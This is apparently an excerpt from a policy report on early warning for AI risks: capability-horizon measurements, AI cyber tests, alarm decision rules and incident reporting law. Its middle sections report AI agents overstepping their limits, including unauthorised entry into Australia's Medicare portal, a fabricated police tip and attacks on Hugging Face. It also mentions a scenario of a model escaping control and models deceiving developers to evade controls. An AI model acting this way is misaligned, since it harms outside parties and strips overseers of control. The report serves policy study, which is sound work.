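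In a revised table published in January, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. At that rate, the horizon doubles about every 3.7 months. In March, METR corrected a mistake that had inflated recent values, and the correction lengthens the doubling time to perhaps 4.3 months.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It had only 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and had measured human times for just five of them.

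On 20 November, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If that rate held throughout, the horizon grew about three and a half times in the six months between the notice and the update. That gap was also longer than the four-month adaptation buffer Epoch AI estimated, so a capability could have appeared in a closed model and reached open-weight ones before METR had a reliable horizon estimate for it.

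A tenfold rise in an AI model's time horizon does not always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This does not explain away the growth in time horizons in 2025 and 2026, because the leading models were already past 30 minutes.

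The other check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of four months, that is nearly five months of progress, so a government that sets a trigger at, say, a 40-hour horizon could act that much too early or too late even if it has the trend right.

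### AISI's cyber measurements

AISI uses a similar method for cyberattack skills and usually reports the horizon at 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. An official planning with the November figure would have expected the horizon to become 2.8 times as long in a year, compared with 5.9 times under the February figure. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted, so neither estimate was a reliable guide to the best models for even six months.

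AISI tested whether its February estimate depended on any one model by leaving models out one at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This kind of check covers only errors in the existing data, so it can't show whether the next model will follow the trend.

The cyber tests were also close to the limit of what they could measure. Only six tasks took experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) so that it can compare models over time. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

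AISI therefore also runs longer simulated attacks on small company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack described earlier in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second attack, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. The version AISI tested shortly before had failed the second attack, so an institution that tests only at each new release can miss an important change. But the networks had no active defenders, and the simulated attacker started with access to them. AISI says the results don't show how models would perform against defended, real-world systems.

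When a model passes nearly every test, planners can still use its score as a minimum estimate of its capability. It is sensible to treat a full score as a warning and prepare for somewhat greater capability until harder tests are ready, because the wait for a precise figure will tend to be longest when progress is fastest.

### Tests, real work and what companies know

High test scores may exaggerate what AI can do in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These rates suggest a 50% horizon (the length of task that agents complete half the time) of around three hours, compared with a work week on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are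 Wrong*, the technology writer Naam calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 to 41 times as long as those seen inside OpenAI and Google, and argues that the gap is growing.

Models have improved fastest at work that a computer can check automatically, such as coding and mathematics. In METR's November update, staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

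How much this should reassure a planner depends on the harm. An attacker can quickly check whether an exploit works, so coding tests are fairly close to the real task. Choosing a promising line of research is much harder to check, and laboratory work with a pathogen probably is too.

AI companies see some signals long before the public does, because they test and use models they have not released. In November, METR published an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. The difference between 12 and 1.9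 is a good reason not to use self-reported productivity as an early warning signal.

Several of the models behind this result had not yet been released. Zvi points out that someone looking only at public models could have argued that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos Preview.

The finding matters for emergency planning. In a 2024 loss-of-control scenario by Wasil and colleagues, an AI assistant speeds up a company's research two to three times. The next model speeds it up ten times and escapes control. The scenario is not a forecast, but a government that had used it to choose signposts would now have reason to ask Anthropic questions.

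Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also depends on Anthropic for access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate most urgently needs more and better evidence.

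Governments could obtain such evidence themselves. Wasil and colleagues propose regularly interviewing developers' employees and placing auditors inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the US think tank CNAS, predicts that voluntary sharing will become less reliable as companies have more to lose from openness. It recommends better protection for whistleblowers and a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing, to accompany any legal duty to report incidents.

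### Signals after release

Once a closed model has a dangerous capability, planners can estimate when cheap or open-weight models will have it too by adding the usual lag to the closed model's release date. This gives them a rough deadline for defences. With AISI's range of four to seven months, a capability first seen in April would reach those models between August and November. Planners should prepare for August, because being too early usually does less harm than being too late.

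Threat intelligence is information about what attackers are trying to do, from sources such as police, security firms and AI companies. It can show that a capability works outside the laboratory. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign in which, by its account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. The company published its findings in November. Two months is reasonable for an investigation but takes up half of a four-month buffer, so other possible targets need an earlier, less detailed warning. If attackers move to open-weight models, which developers cannot monitor, companies may find fewer cases even as the threat grows.

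Near misses are valuable because they are more common than disasters. A rise from 50 near misses a year to 100 is clear within a year, provided people's willingness to report has stayed the same, whereas a rise from one serious incident a year to two can't be distinguished from chance for several years. Organisations also have to recognise a near miss as a warning. In experiments by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, published in 2008, participants rated the manager of a space mission that avoided disaster by luck about as highly as the manager of a successful one.

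Harm that has already happened is the most convincing signal, but a lack of harm so far is weak evidence of safety. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If a hundred hospitals go a year without an AI-enabled attack, each could still have about a 3% chance of one the next year. Labour-market statistics are similarly weak evidence that job losses are not coming, because they record losses only after they happen.

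### Statistical signs of a tipping point

Some researchers hope to detect an approaching crisis without knowing its cause. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, a 2009 paper by Marten Scheffer and colleagues in *Nature*, describes signs that appear in many systems before an abrupt change, such as a clear lake turning murky. As a system loses stability, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Each measurement then resembles the previous one more closely, and the fluctuations grow.

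A simple model shows why. Suppose a fraction a of any disturbance remains after each week, and small random shocks of constant size keep arriving. The variance of the fluctuations is then proportional to 1/(1 − a²). If a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples, and a disturbance takes six to seven weeks to halve instead of one.

The method needs a long, frequent record of a system that is losing stability gradually. It fails if a large shock pushes a stable system into a different state, if conditions change faster than the system can respond, or if the data are too sparse to show the slowdown. Larger shocks can also increase the variance even when the system is as stable as before.

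These conditions rule out most AI warnings, because a new model with an unexpected ability is a sudden shock with no long record of stable behaviour before it. The idea may be more useful for the services that AI could disrupt. If a hospital group takes longer each month to clear the backlog after minor computer faults, it is probably less able to cope with a major one, whatever the cause.

### When an uncertain alarm justifies action

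No signal here is good enough for an institution to wait until it is sure. The cost-loss rule, which meteorologists developed for decisions about weather, gives a simple standard. If acting costs C and avoids a loss L that would otherwise occur with probability p, then acting is worthwhile when C is less than p × L. In other words, act when

p > C / L.

If acting prevents only part of the damage, L is just that part.

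Suppose a security centre watches 200 hospitals for 50 weeks, or 10,000 hospital-weeks, and a serious attack occurs in 1% of them. The centre's alarm goes off before 80% of attacks, but also in 10% of hospital-weeks without one. That makes 80 alarms for the 100 attacks and 990 alarms in the 9,900 hospital-weeks without an attack. Of the 1,070 alarms, 80 are genuine, so an alarm raises p from 1% to about 7.5%.

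If taking exposed systems offline costs 2 and avoids a loss of 100, the hospital should do so whenever the chance of that loss exceeds 2%. It should act on every alarm, even though more than nine in ten are false.

| Policy | Cost of acting | Loss from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Act every week | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Act on every alarm | 2,140 | 2,000 | 4,140 |
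| Act on half the alarms, at random | 1,070 | 6,000 | 7,070 |

The least reliable number in such a calculation is usually the base rate, here 1%. For an unprecedented AI event, nobody knows it within a factor of ten. If the base rate were 0.1%, the probability of the event after an alarm would be only 0.8%, and the hospital should not act. The break-even base rate is about 0.25%. As with the hospital group's choice of backup, experts need not agree on the odds, provided their estimates all lie on the same side of the break-even point.

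### Alarm fatigue

The policy of acting on every alarm works only if people keep doing so after a long run of false ones. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, warned that an estimated 85% to 99% of alarms from medical devices needed no clinical response, and that hospital staff were turning them down, switching them off or ignoring them. The Commission had received reports of 80 deaths in alarm-related events over three and a half years.

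False alarms can also make public warnings less effective. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compared US regions with different rates of false tornado warnings. It found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. The regions may have differed in other ways, but the size of the effect suggests that planners should count lost trust as part of the cost of acting. In the hospital example, acting on an alarm stops being worthwhile once the full cost of acting exceeds about 7.5.

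Raising the alarm's threshold would reduce fatigue but miss more attacks. Matching the response to the strength of the evidence is often better. A first alarm might prompt a cheap step, such as checking backups and calling in an extra technician. If a second, independent alarm with the same accuracy also goes off, the probability of an attack rises from 7.5% to about 39%, which would justify a response costing up to 39.

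A second warning signal must be independent of the first to confirm it, and AI signals often aren't. METR and AISI test many of the same models in similar ways, and newspapers then report those results. An analyst who counts these as separate confirmations will be too confident. A capability test combined with police reports of actual misuse would be stronger evidence, because the two are less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

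### How Europe watches for new drugs

The European Union has run an early warning system since 1997 for new psychoactive substances, which are drugs that international law does not yet control. Chemists can often produce a new one by slightly changing a banned molecule. Like AI developers, these chemists work faster than legislators. The European Union Drugs Agency coordinates the system, which covers the 27 EU countries, Norway and Turkey.

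1. **Detection.** A police, customs or hospital laboratory identifies a substance that is new to Europe. The country's national contact point reports it to the agency.
2. **Warning.** The agency sends the chemical details to the whole network, so that other laboratories can recognise the substance.
3. **Monitoring.** Countries report seizures, poisonings and deaths. The agency can watch a substance more closely or issue a health alert.
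4. **Initial report.** If the agency sees signs of a Europe-wide risk, it asks countries for more information and has five weeks to report.
5. **Risk assessment.** The European Commission has two weeks to request a full assessment, which the agency's scientific committee must complete within six weeks.
6. **Control.** The Commission can add the substance to the EU's legal definition of a drug. Member states then have six months to change their own laws.

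The deadlines in the last three steps, which have applied since 2018, add up to about nine months, not counting the time the Commission takes to prepare its decision. An AI capability could spread to open-weight models in half that time. But the system can issue warnings before a ban, so a hospital can learn what to test for and a drug service can warn its clients while officials are still collecting evidence for the legal decision.

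European countries reported about 100 new substances in 2014 and 47 in 2024. By the end of 2024, the agency was monitoring more than 1,000. The danger may not have fallen as much as the number of new substances, because some recent ones are extremely potent. All seven new synthetic opioids reported in 2024 were nitazenes, which can kill in tiny amounts. It is hard to say how many deaths the system has prevented, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

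An AI version would need an equivalent of the chemical details, so that the next institution could recognise the same threat. For malware or a fraud technique, this could be a technical description with examples. A general ability to find software flaws is harder to describe, and it may change with the next version of a model. The drugs system also starts after a substance is already on the market. This works because a new drug, like a new type of fraud, usually harms a few people before it harms many. A network of this kind would start too late for a harm that could be catastrophic the first time it occurs.

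## Who must report an incident, to whom and how fast?

Europe's drug warning system depends on laboratories reporting what they find. When an AI agent does something it shouldn't, the company running it is usually the first to know, and the people affected may never find out unless the company tells them. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing. About half reached an outside party, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, whose own count of incidents is over 80.

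Some of these cases took months to become public. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and nobody noticed for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model.

### What counts as an incident

In US cybersecurity law, an incident is an event that actually or imminently endangers information or a computer system, or that violates security rules. This definition focuses on the victim's system. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies added a definition for incidents caused by an AI system, in a set of voluntary practices for AI developers. The agencies are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency; and CISA, which helps protect US infrastructure from cyberattacks. They write "SI", for super intelligence,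 because a recent executive order directs US officials to use that term instead of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

The National Law Review sets out the new terms. In an SI control incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set, either to define the task or to keep humans in charge. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it.

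Suppose a company asks an AI agent to test its payroll software. If the agent finds a password and uses it to enter a supplier's network, that is a control incident. If a monitor blocks the agent as it tries to log in, that is a near miss. But if the agent enters the network because an attacker hid an instruction in a web page it was reading, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so the event is an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

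The supplier suffers the same intrusion in the first and third cases. The distinction between them helps investigators decide whether to fix the model or block an attacker. It is less useful for deciding whether to send a first report, because the company may need weeks to find out why the agent acted. First reports would arrive sooner if the reporting rule depended on what the agent did and left the cause for a later report.

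### What the laws require

The US definitions do not legally require anyone to report incidents. The table compares four sets of rules that require the companies they cover to report, or soon will.

| Rules | Who reports | What | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | Authority in the country where it happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach |
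| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's parameters | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other harms |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
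| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Much the same as California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The code of practice is voluntary, but it spells out a binding duty in Article 55 of the AI Act to report serious incidents "without undue delay". That duty has applied since August 2025. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

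California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over a model, but only if somebody is hurt or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The only near miss a developer must report is one where a model deceives the developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

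Under all four sets of rules, the deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. A short deadline therefore has no effect on incidents the company fails to notice, and on its own gives the company no reason to look harder for them.

A US Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

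### Does Article 73 apply yet?

Lawyers, including the US firm Jones Walker (2025), told companies to expect Article 73 to apply from August 2026, with reporting deadlines of two to 15 days. In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit decisions, policing and medical devices.

Formally, Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. The preamble to the postponing law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), confirms 2 August 2026 as the general starting date.

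In practice, though, the article has little or nothing to apply to yet. It binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk (Section 1 of Chapter III) start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. This conclusion is inferred from how the provisions fit together, and the Commission or a court could read them differently.

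Many systems will stay outside the duty even then. If a company has sold one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. For AI used in hiring and policing, that system will start 16 months after its formal date, a delay about four times as long as the adaptation buffer Epoch AI estimated. For now, Europe depends mainly on reports from developers of general-purpose models. The Omnibus did not delay their duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

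### A proposed 24-hour rule

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a US law that would work much faster. Alejandro Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, models it on existing rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. He argues that the worst accidents in these fields could kill thousands of people quickly, and that frontier AI may soon carry the same risk.

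Before releasing a frontier model, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled person without security training to find and exploit software flaws. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the case. If such a person used the model to hack into a company, the developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at most. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, examine the model and the developer's records, and require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness.

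The definition has two advantages over California's. It covers near misses, because evidence can weaken a claim before anyone is hurt. It also settles what counts as an incident before anything goes wrong, so a company under pressure has less room to argue that an awkward event doesn't qualify.

However, the company writes the case, and it would not have to report an event that none of its claims anticipated. It could also reduce its reporting by making fewer or vaguer claims, so the agency would need to review the case before release. If the case made too many detailed claims, almost every new trick for getting around a model's safeguards would weaken one of them a little, and the agency might receive hundreds of minor reports on the same 24-hour deadline as serious ones. A threshold for how much the evidence must change would help, though somebody would have to choose it.

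Ortega limits the proposal to publicly released models but notes that developers could also write cases for models they use internally. That extension looks necessary because many of the 2026 incidents involved agents that companies were still training or testing.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance payments. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

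The table shows when a notice would have been due under different deadlines, counting from the day OpenAI became aware. The ranges run from 1 August to 31 August.

| Event or deadline | Days after the access |
|---|---|
| OpenAI becomes aware | 44–74 |
| 24 hours later | 45–75 |
| 72 hours later | 47–77 |
| 5 days later | 49–79 |
| 15 days later | 59–89 |
| OpenAI tells the government | 84 |

At least half of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the incident, so no reporting deadline could have prevented that part. A 24-hour rule would have shortened the delay by between nine and 39 days. A 15-day rule might not have shortened it at all, because if OpenAI found out after 26 August, it told Australia within 15 days.

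No existing duty clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia sooner. California's law would not cover the access unless somebody was hurt or the agent had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. New York's law had not yet taken effect. The EU code of practice comes closest, since OpenAI has signed it and it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But it is debatable whether the code covers an intrusion outside Europe by an agent in training or testing, and any report would go to the EU, not Australia. Australia's privacy law requires an organisation to assess a suspected breach of personal data within 30 days and to notify the regulator and the people affected if serious harm is likely. That organisation would have been Services Australia, which could not start an assessment until it learned of the breach.

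The operator of an agent had no duty to tell the owner of the system it entered. The owner can change passwords, check its logs and look for anything the agent left behind, whereas a regulator on another continent can do little except pass on the message. The US practices of October recommend that operators notify the parties whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target. TechRadar's complaint that the practices leave victims out is fair about their intended audience, which is organisations that train and test agents, but it overlooks this recommendation. The recommendation is voluntary, and it came five weeks after Australia heard from OpenAI.

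### Why pilots report their own mistakes

NIST's workshop presentation *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident reporting, which is a formal notice to an authority, from information sharing, which is a continuing exchange that helps everyone learn. Legal duties suit incident reporting, but near misses mostly belong under information sharing, because the people who caused a near miss may be the only ones who know about it, and they can usually keep quiet.

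Aviation found a way to get these reports. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for it, but the space agency NASA runs it and has no power to punish anybody. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics report things that went wrong. NASA's analysts may call the sender for details. They then remove the names and return the part of the form that identifies the sender. Next, they alert whoever can fix an urgent hazard and add the anonymous account to a public database.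 The system has received more than two million reports.

Anonymity removes one reason for silence, and the FAA adds a reason to report. It may not use a report to punish the sender, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If it learns of a rule violation in some other way, it still records the violation but waives the penalty, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent and did not involve an accident, a crime or a lack of competence;
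- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the past five years;
- the person can prove that they sent a report within ten days.

A pilot who makes a mistake therefore has something to gain by reporting it quickly, even if nobody else noticed.

Parts of this would transfer to AI quite easily. An independent body could receive reports from engineers and testers as well as from companies, and could exclude accidents, crimes and deliberate acts from the protection. Reports of AI incidents might be better evidence than reports based on a pilot's memory, because companies can attach logs of what an agent did.

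Anonymity is harder to protect in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft on the same routes, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an account of an unusual event may be enough to identify the company and even the team. An AI reporting system would probably have to publish less detail or delay publication until it could group several similar events.

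The incentive also needs to change, because an AI engineer has no licence to lose and a waived penalty is worth little to them. They are more likely to fear losing their job or being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement, so protection from their employer is the closer equivalent. SB 53 already protects some employees who report serious risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends wider protection from retaliation, a secure line to a government body and possibly payments to offset the damage to a whistleblower's career.

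CSET notes that companies hesitate to report harm because it may hurt their reputation. The ASRS bargain could help here too, but only where a company faces a penalty that the government can waive, and few AI near misses currently break any rule. A regulator could create the incentive by requiring companies to report serious incidents and treating them more leniently if they had promptly reported the near misses that came before.

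A rise in reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) doesn't necessarily mean more danger, as with any count of near misses, so the system is useful mainly for the hazards its reports describe.

### Incidents that cross borders

The Medicare case involved two friendly governments, and the delay arose inside a company. A government that knows about an incident may choose not to tell a rival. Nuclear power and public health both have treaties meant to prevent this.

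The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It sets no deadline in hours, but it requires a country to notify others "forthwith" if an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and matter for another country's safety. The country must tell those that may be affected what happened, when and where, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must then supply information that helps them protect people, such as the likely cause, the amount released and the weather.

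The International Health Regulations do set one. A country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international public health emergency. Officials decide by answering four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

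National authorities must notify the WHO if they answer yes to any two of the assessment questions. They have 48 hours to assess an urgent report and another 24 to notify, so the WHO may hear about it up to three days after it reaches them. A few diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza, must always be reported.

These questions would suit AI better than California's injury threshold. The Medicare access was unusual and had already crossed a border, so the answer to two of the questions would be yes even if nobody was harmed. The fourth question also shows why governments hesitate to report, since a country that reports an outbreak may lose trade. The regulations partly allow for this by letting the WHO act on unofficial reports and ask a country to confirm them within 24 hours. Countries do not always reply in time. The WHO picked up a notice about pneumonia cases in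 Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and asked China for information the next day, but Chinese officials did not reply until 3 January.

Unreported incidents would be harder to detect under an AI treaty than under a nuclear one. Sweden could measure the radiation from Chernobyl and work out roughly where it came from, but an intrusion by an AI agent may look like any other hacking attempt, and routing it through rented servers can hide who ran the agent.

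On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, Axios reported. As of early October, the two governments had yet to hold their next exchange, due by November. The channel allows officials to send a warning quickly but does not oblige them to send one. For it to work like the nuclear convention or the health regulations, the governments would need to agree which events require a message and, preferably, set a deadline for sending it. Each would also need a domestic reporting law, because it can pass on only what its own companies have told it.

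### Can the recipient do anything?

A report may achieve little if the office that receives it lacks the power, staff or expertise to respond. California's Office of Emergency Services coordinates responses to fires and earthquakes, and SB 53 gives it no power to stop a model. It can pass reports to other state agencies or the federal government. From 2027 it must also publish an annual summary without names, which is useful for lawmakers but too slow to warn the next victim. Under the US practices, voluntary reports go to the NSA and to CAISI, which has been renamed CAISSI to include "super intelligence". CAISSI has expertise in the models, but it is part of a standards institute and is not a regulator.

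The EU's AI Office is better equipped. Under the Omnibus, it can inspect companies, demand access to the AI systems it supervises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. But if a national authority asks it to investigate a suspected violation, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. It can act sooner, but Epoch AI estimates that the whole adaptation buffer is also four months.

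Agents may also act too quickly for any report to stop them. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants at NIST's May workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. When hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, a form due in 15 days would not have helped during it.

The objection is strongest against laws that only name a recipient. But not every recipient needs the power to give orders. ASRS has no such power, and it is useful because its analysts know whom to call at the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer. CSET suggests a similar role for a US government body, which would receive sensitive reports and pass them to agencies that can act on them, such as the Department of Homeland Security. A small staff can do this if the reports are comparable. ExecutiveGov's *NIST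 Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* says the workshop's recommendations include common reporting formats and contracts that require suppliers to notify their customers.

A workable law would therefore send different information to different people. The owner of an affected system needs a short notice within a day or so, even if the cause is unknown. An agency with the power to order containment needs the same notice if the agent may still be running or other systems are exposed. The full explanation can follow weeks later, and near misses can go to an independent body that removes the names and shares the lessons. Governments can test such a law by sending the responsible office a realistic report on a Saturday night and timing how long it takes to reach somebody who can act.

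## How does a warning become a decision to act?

A warning can reach the right people in time and still fail to change their decision. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* in the cold weather forecast for the next morning. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters and let hot gas escape. NASA managers disputed the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members.

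The evidence looked ambiguous partly because the discussion on the night before the Challenger launch covered only earlier flights with damaged seals, some of which had taken off in warm weather. The presidential commission on the accident later added the flights without damage and found that seals had been damaged on all four flights below 65°F (18°C), but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. Responsibility for acting on the warning was also unclear. The officials who made the final decision never learned of the engineers' objection, because managers below them had treated it as settled. The drawbacks of another delay were also visible, since the launch had already slipped several times, whereas an accident was only a possibility.

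Similar obstacles slow decisions about AI and cyberattacks. In late November 2026, the Greek news site ot.gr, relaying Newsweek, reported recent disruptions including an hours-long Microsoft outage, a nationwide grounding of US flights and a security incident involving JPMorgan Chase customer data. Officials said they had no evidence so far that coordinated or malicious action had caused the wider disruption. Anyone deciding whether the country was under attack had several alarming incidents to consider but little evidence that they shared a cause.

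Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, told Newsweek that security experts had spent four years asking for safer AI releases and better defences, without success. She also described a dilemma that discourages early action. An organisation that installs security fixes at machine speed may break a system it depends on, but one that waits stays exposed to attackers who use AI. People will probably blame the manager who ordered a hasty fix if it causes an outage, but they may blame a break-in on the attacker.

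An official who follows the cost-loss rule will often act on false alarms and then have to defend the expense to people who saw nothing happen. It helps if the institution has agreed beforehand who will act, at what point and how.

### Named owners and severity scales

A hospital group might require its duty manager to disconnect exposed systems after a second independent alarm, without asking the board, and to explain the decision the next day. The rule should also name a deputy and set a default action in case neither person answers within half an hour. Otherwise, missed calls would leave the systems connected.

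Governments use severity scales to assign responsibility across many organisations. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has sorted cyber incidents into six categories since 2018, ranging from attacks on individuals to a national cyber emergency, and lists who typically responds to each and what they do. The US Cyber Incident Severity Schema also has six levels.

| Level | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
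| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or insignificant |
| 1 | Green | Unlikely to have wider effects |
| 2 | Yellow | May have wider effects |
| 3 | Orange | Likely to have a measurable effect on, for example, national security, public safety or the economy |
| 4 | Red | Likely to have a significant effect on such areas |
| 5 | Black | Imminent threat to critical infrastructure, the stability of the government or lives |

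An incident at level 3 or above counts as significant, and federal agencies can form a joint group to coordinate the response. The FBI leads the investigation, CISA helps the affected organisations, and intelligence agencies analyse the threat.

Two agencies could still grade the same attack differently. CISSM's *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019) points out that the presidential directive behind the scale provided no standard method for ranking incidents. The Cyber Policy Portal, a database of national cyber policies, describes a US scoring system that does. Officials score an incident on several factors and take a weighted average, which gives a number from 0 to 100 and a priority from "baseline" to "emergency". This makes grading more consistent, but an average can hide a very high score on one factor. If four factors are weighted equally, an incident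 that scores 100 on one and 20 on the other three gets only 40.

The plan for using the US scale, the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, dates from 2016 and also needs updating. CISA released its *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update Public Comment Draft* (2024) on 16 December 2024 and later extended the comment deadline to 14 February 2025. The draft is marked as "pre-decisional" and not representing the government's final position. More than 21 months after comments closed, ot.gr still described it as a draft. Even a final version would leave much to decide during an incident. According to The Record, CISA officials called the draft a general outline rather than a strict instruction manual.

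### Which AI incidents should go to the top?

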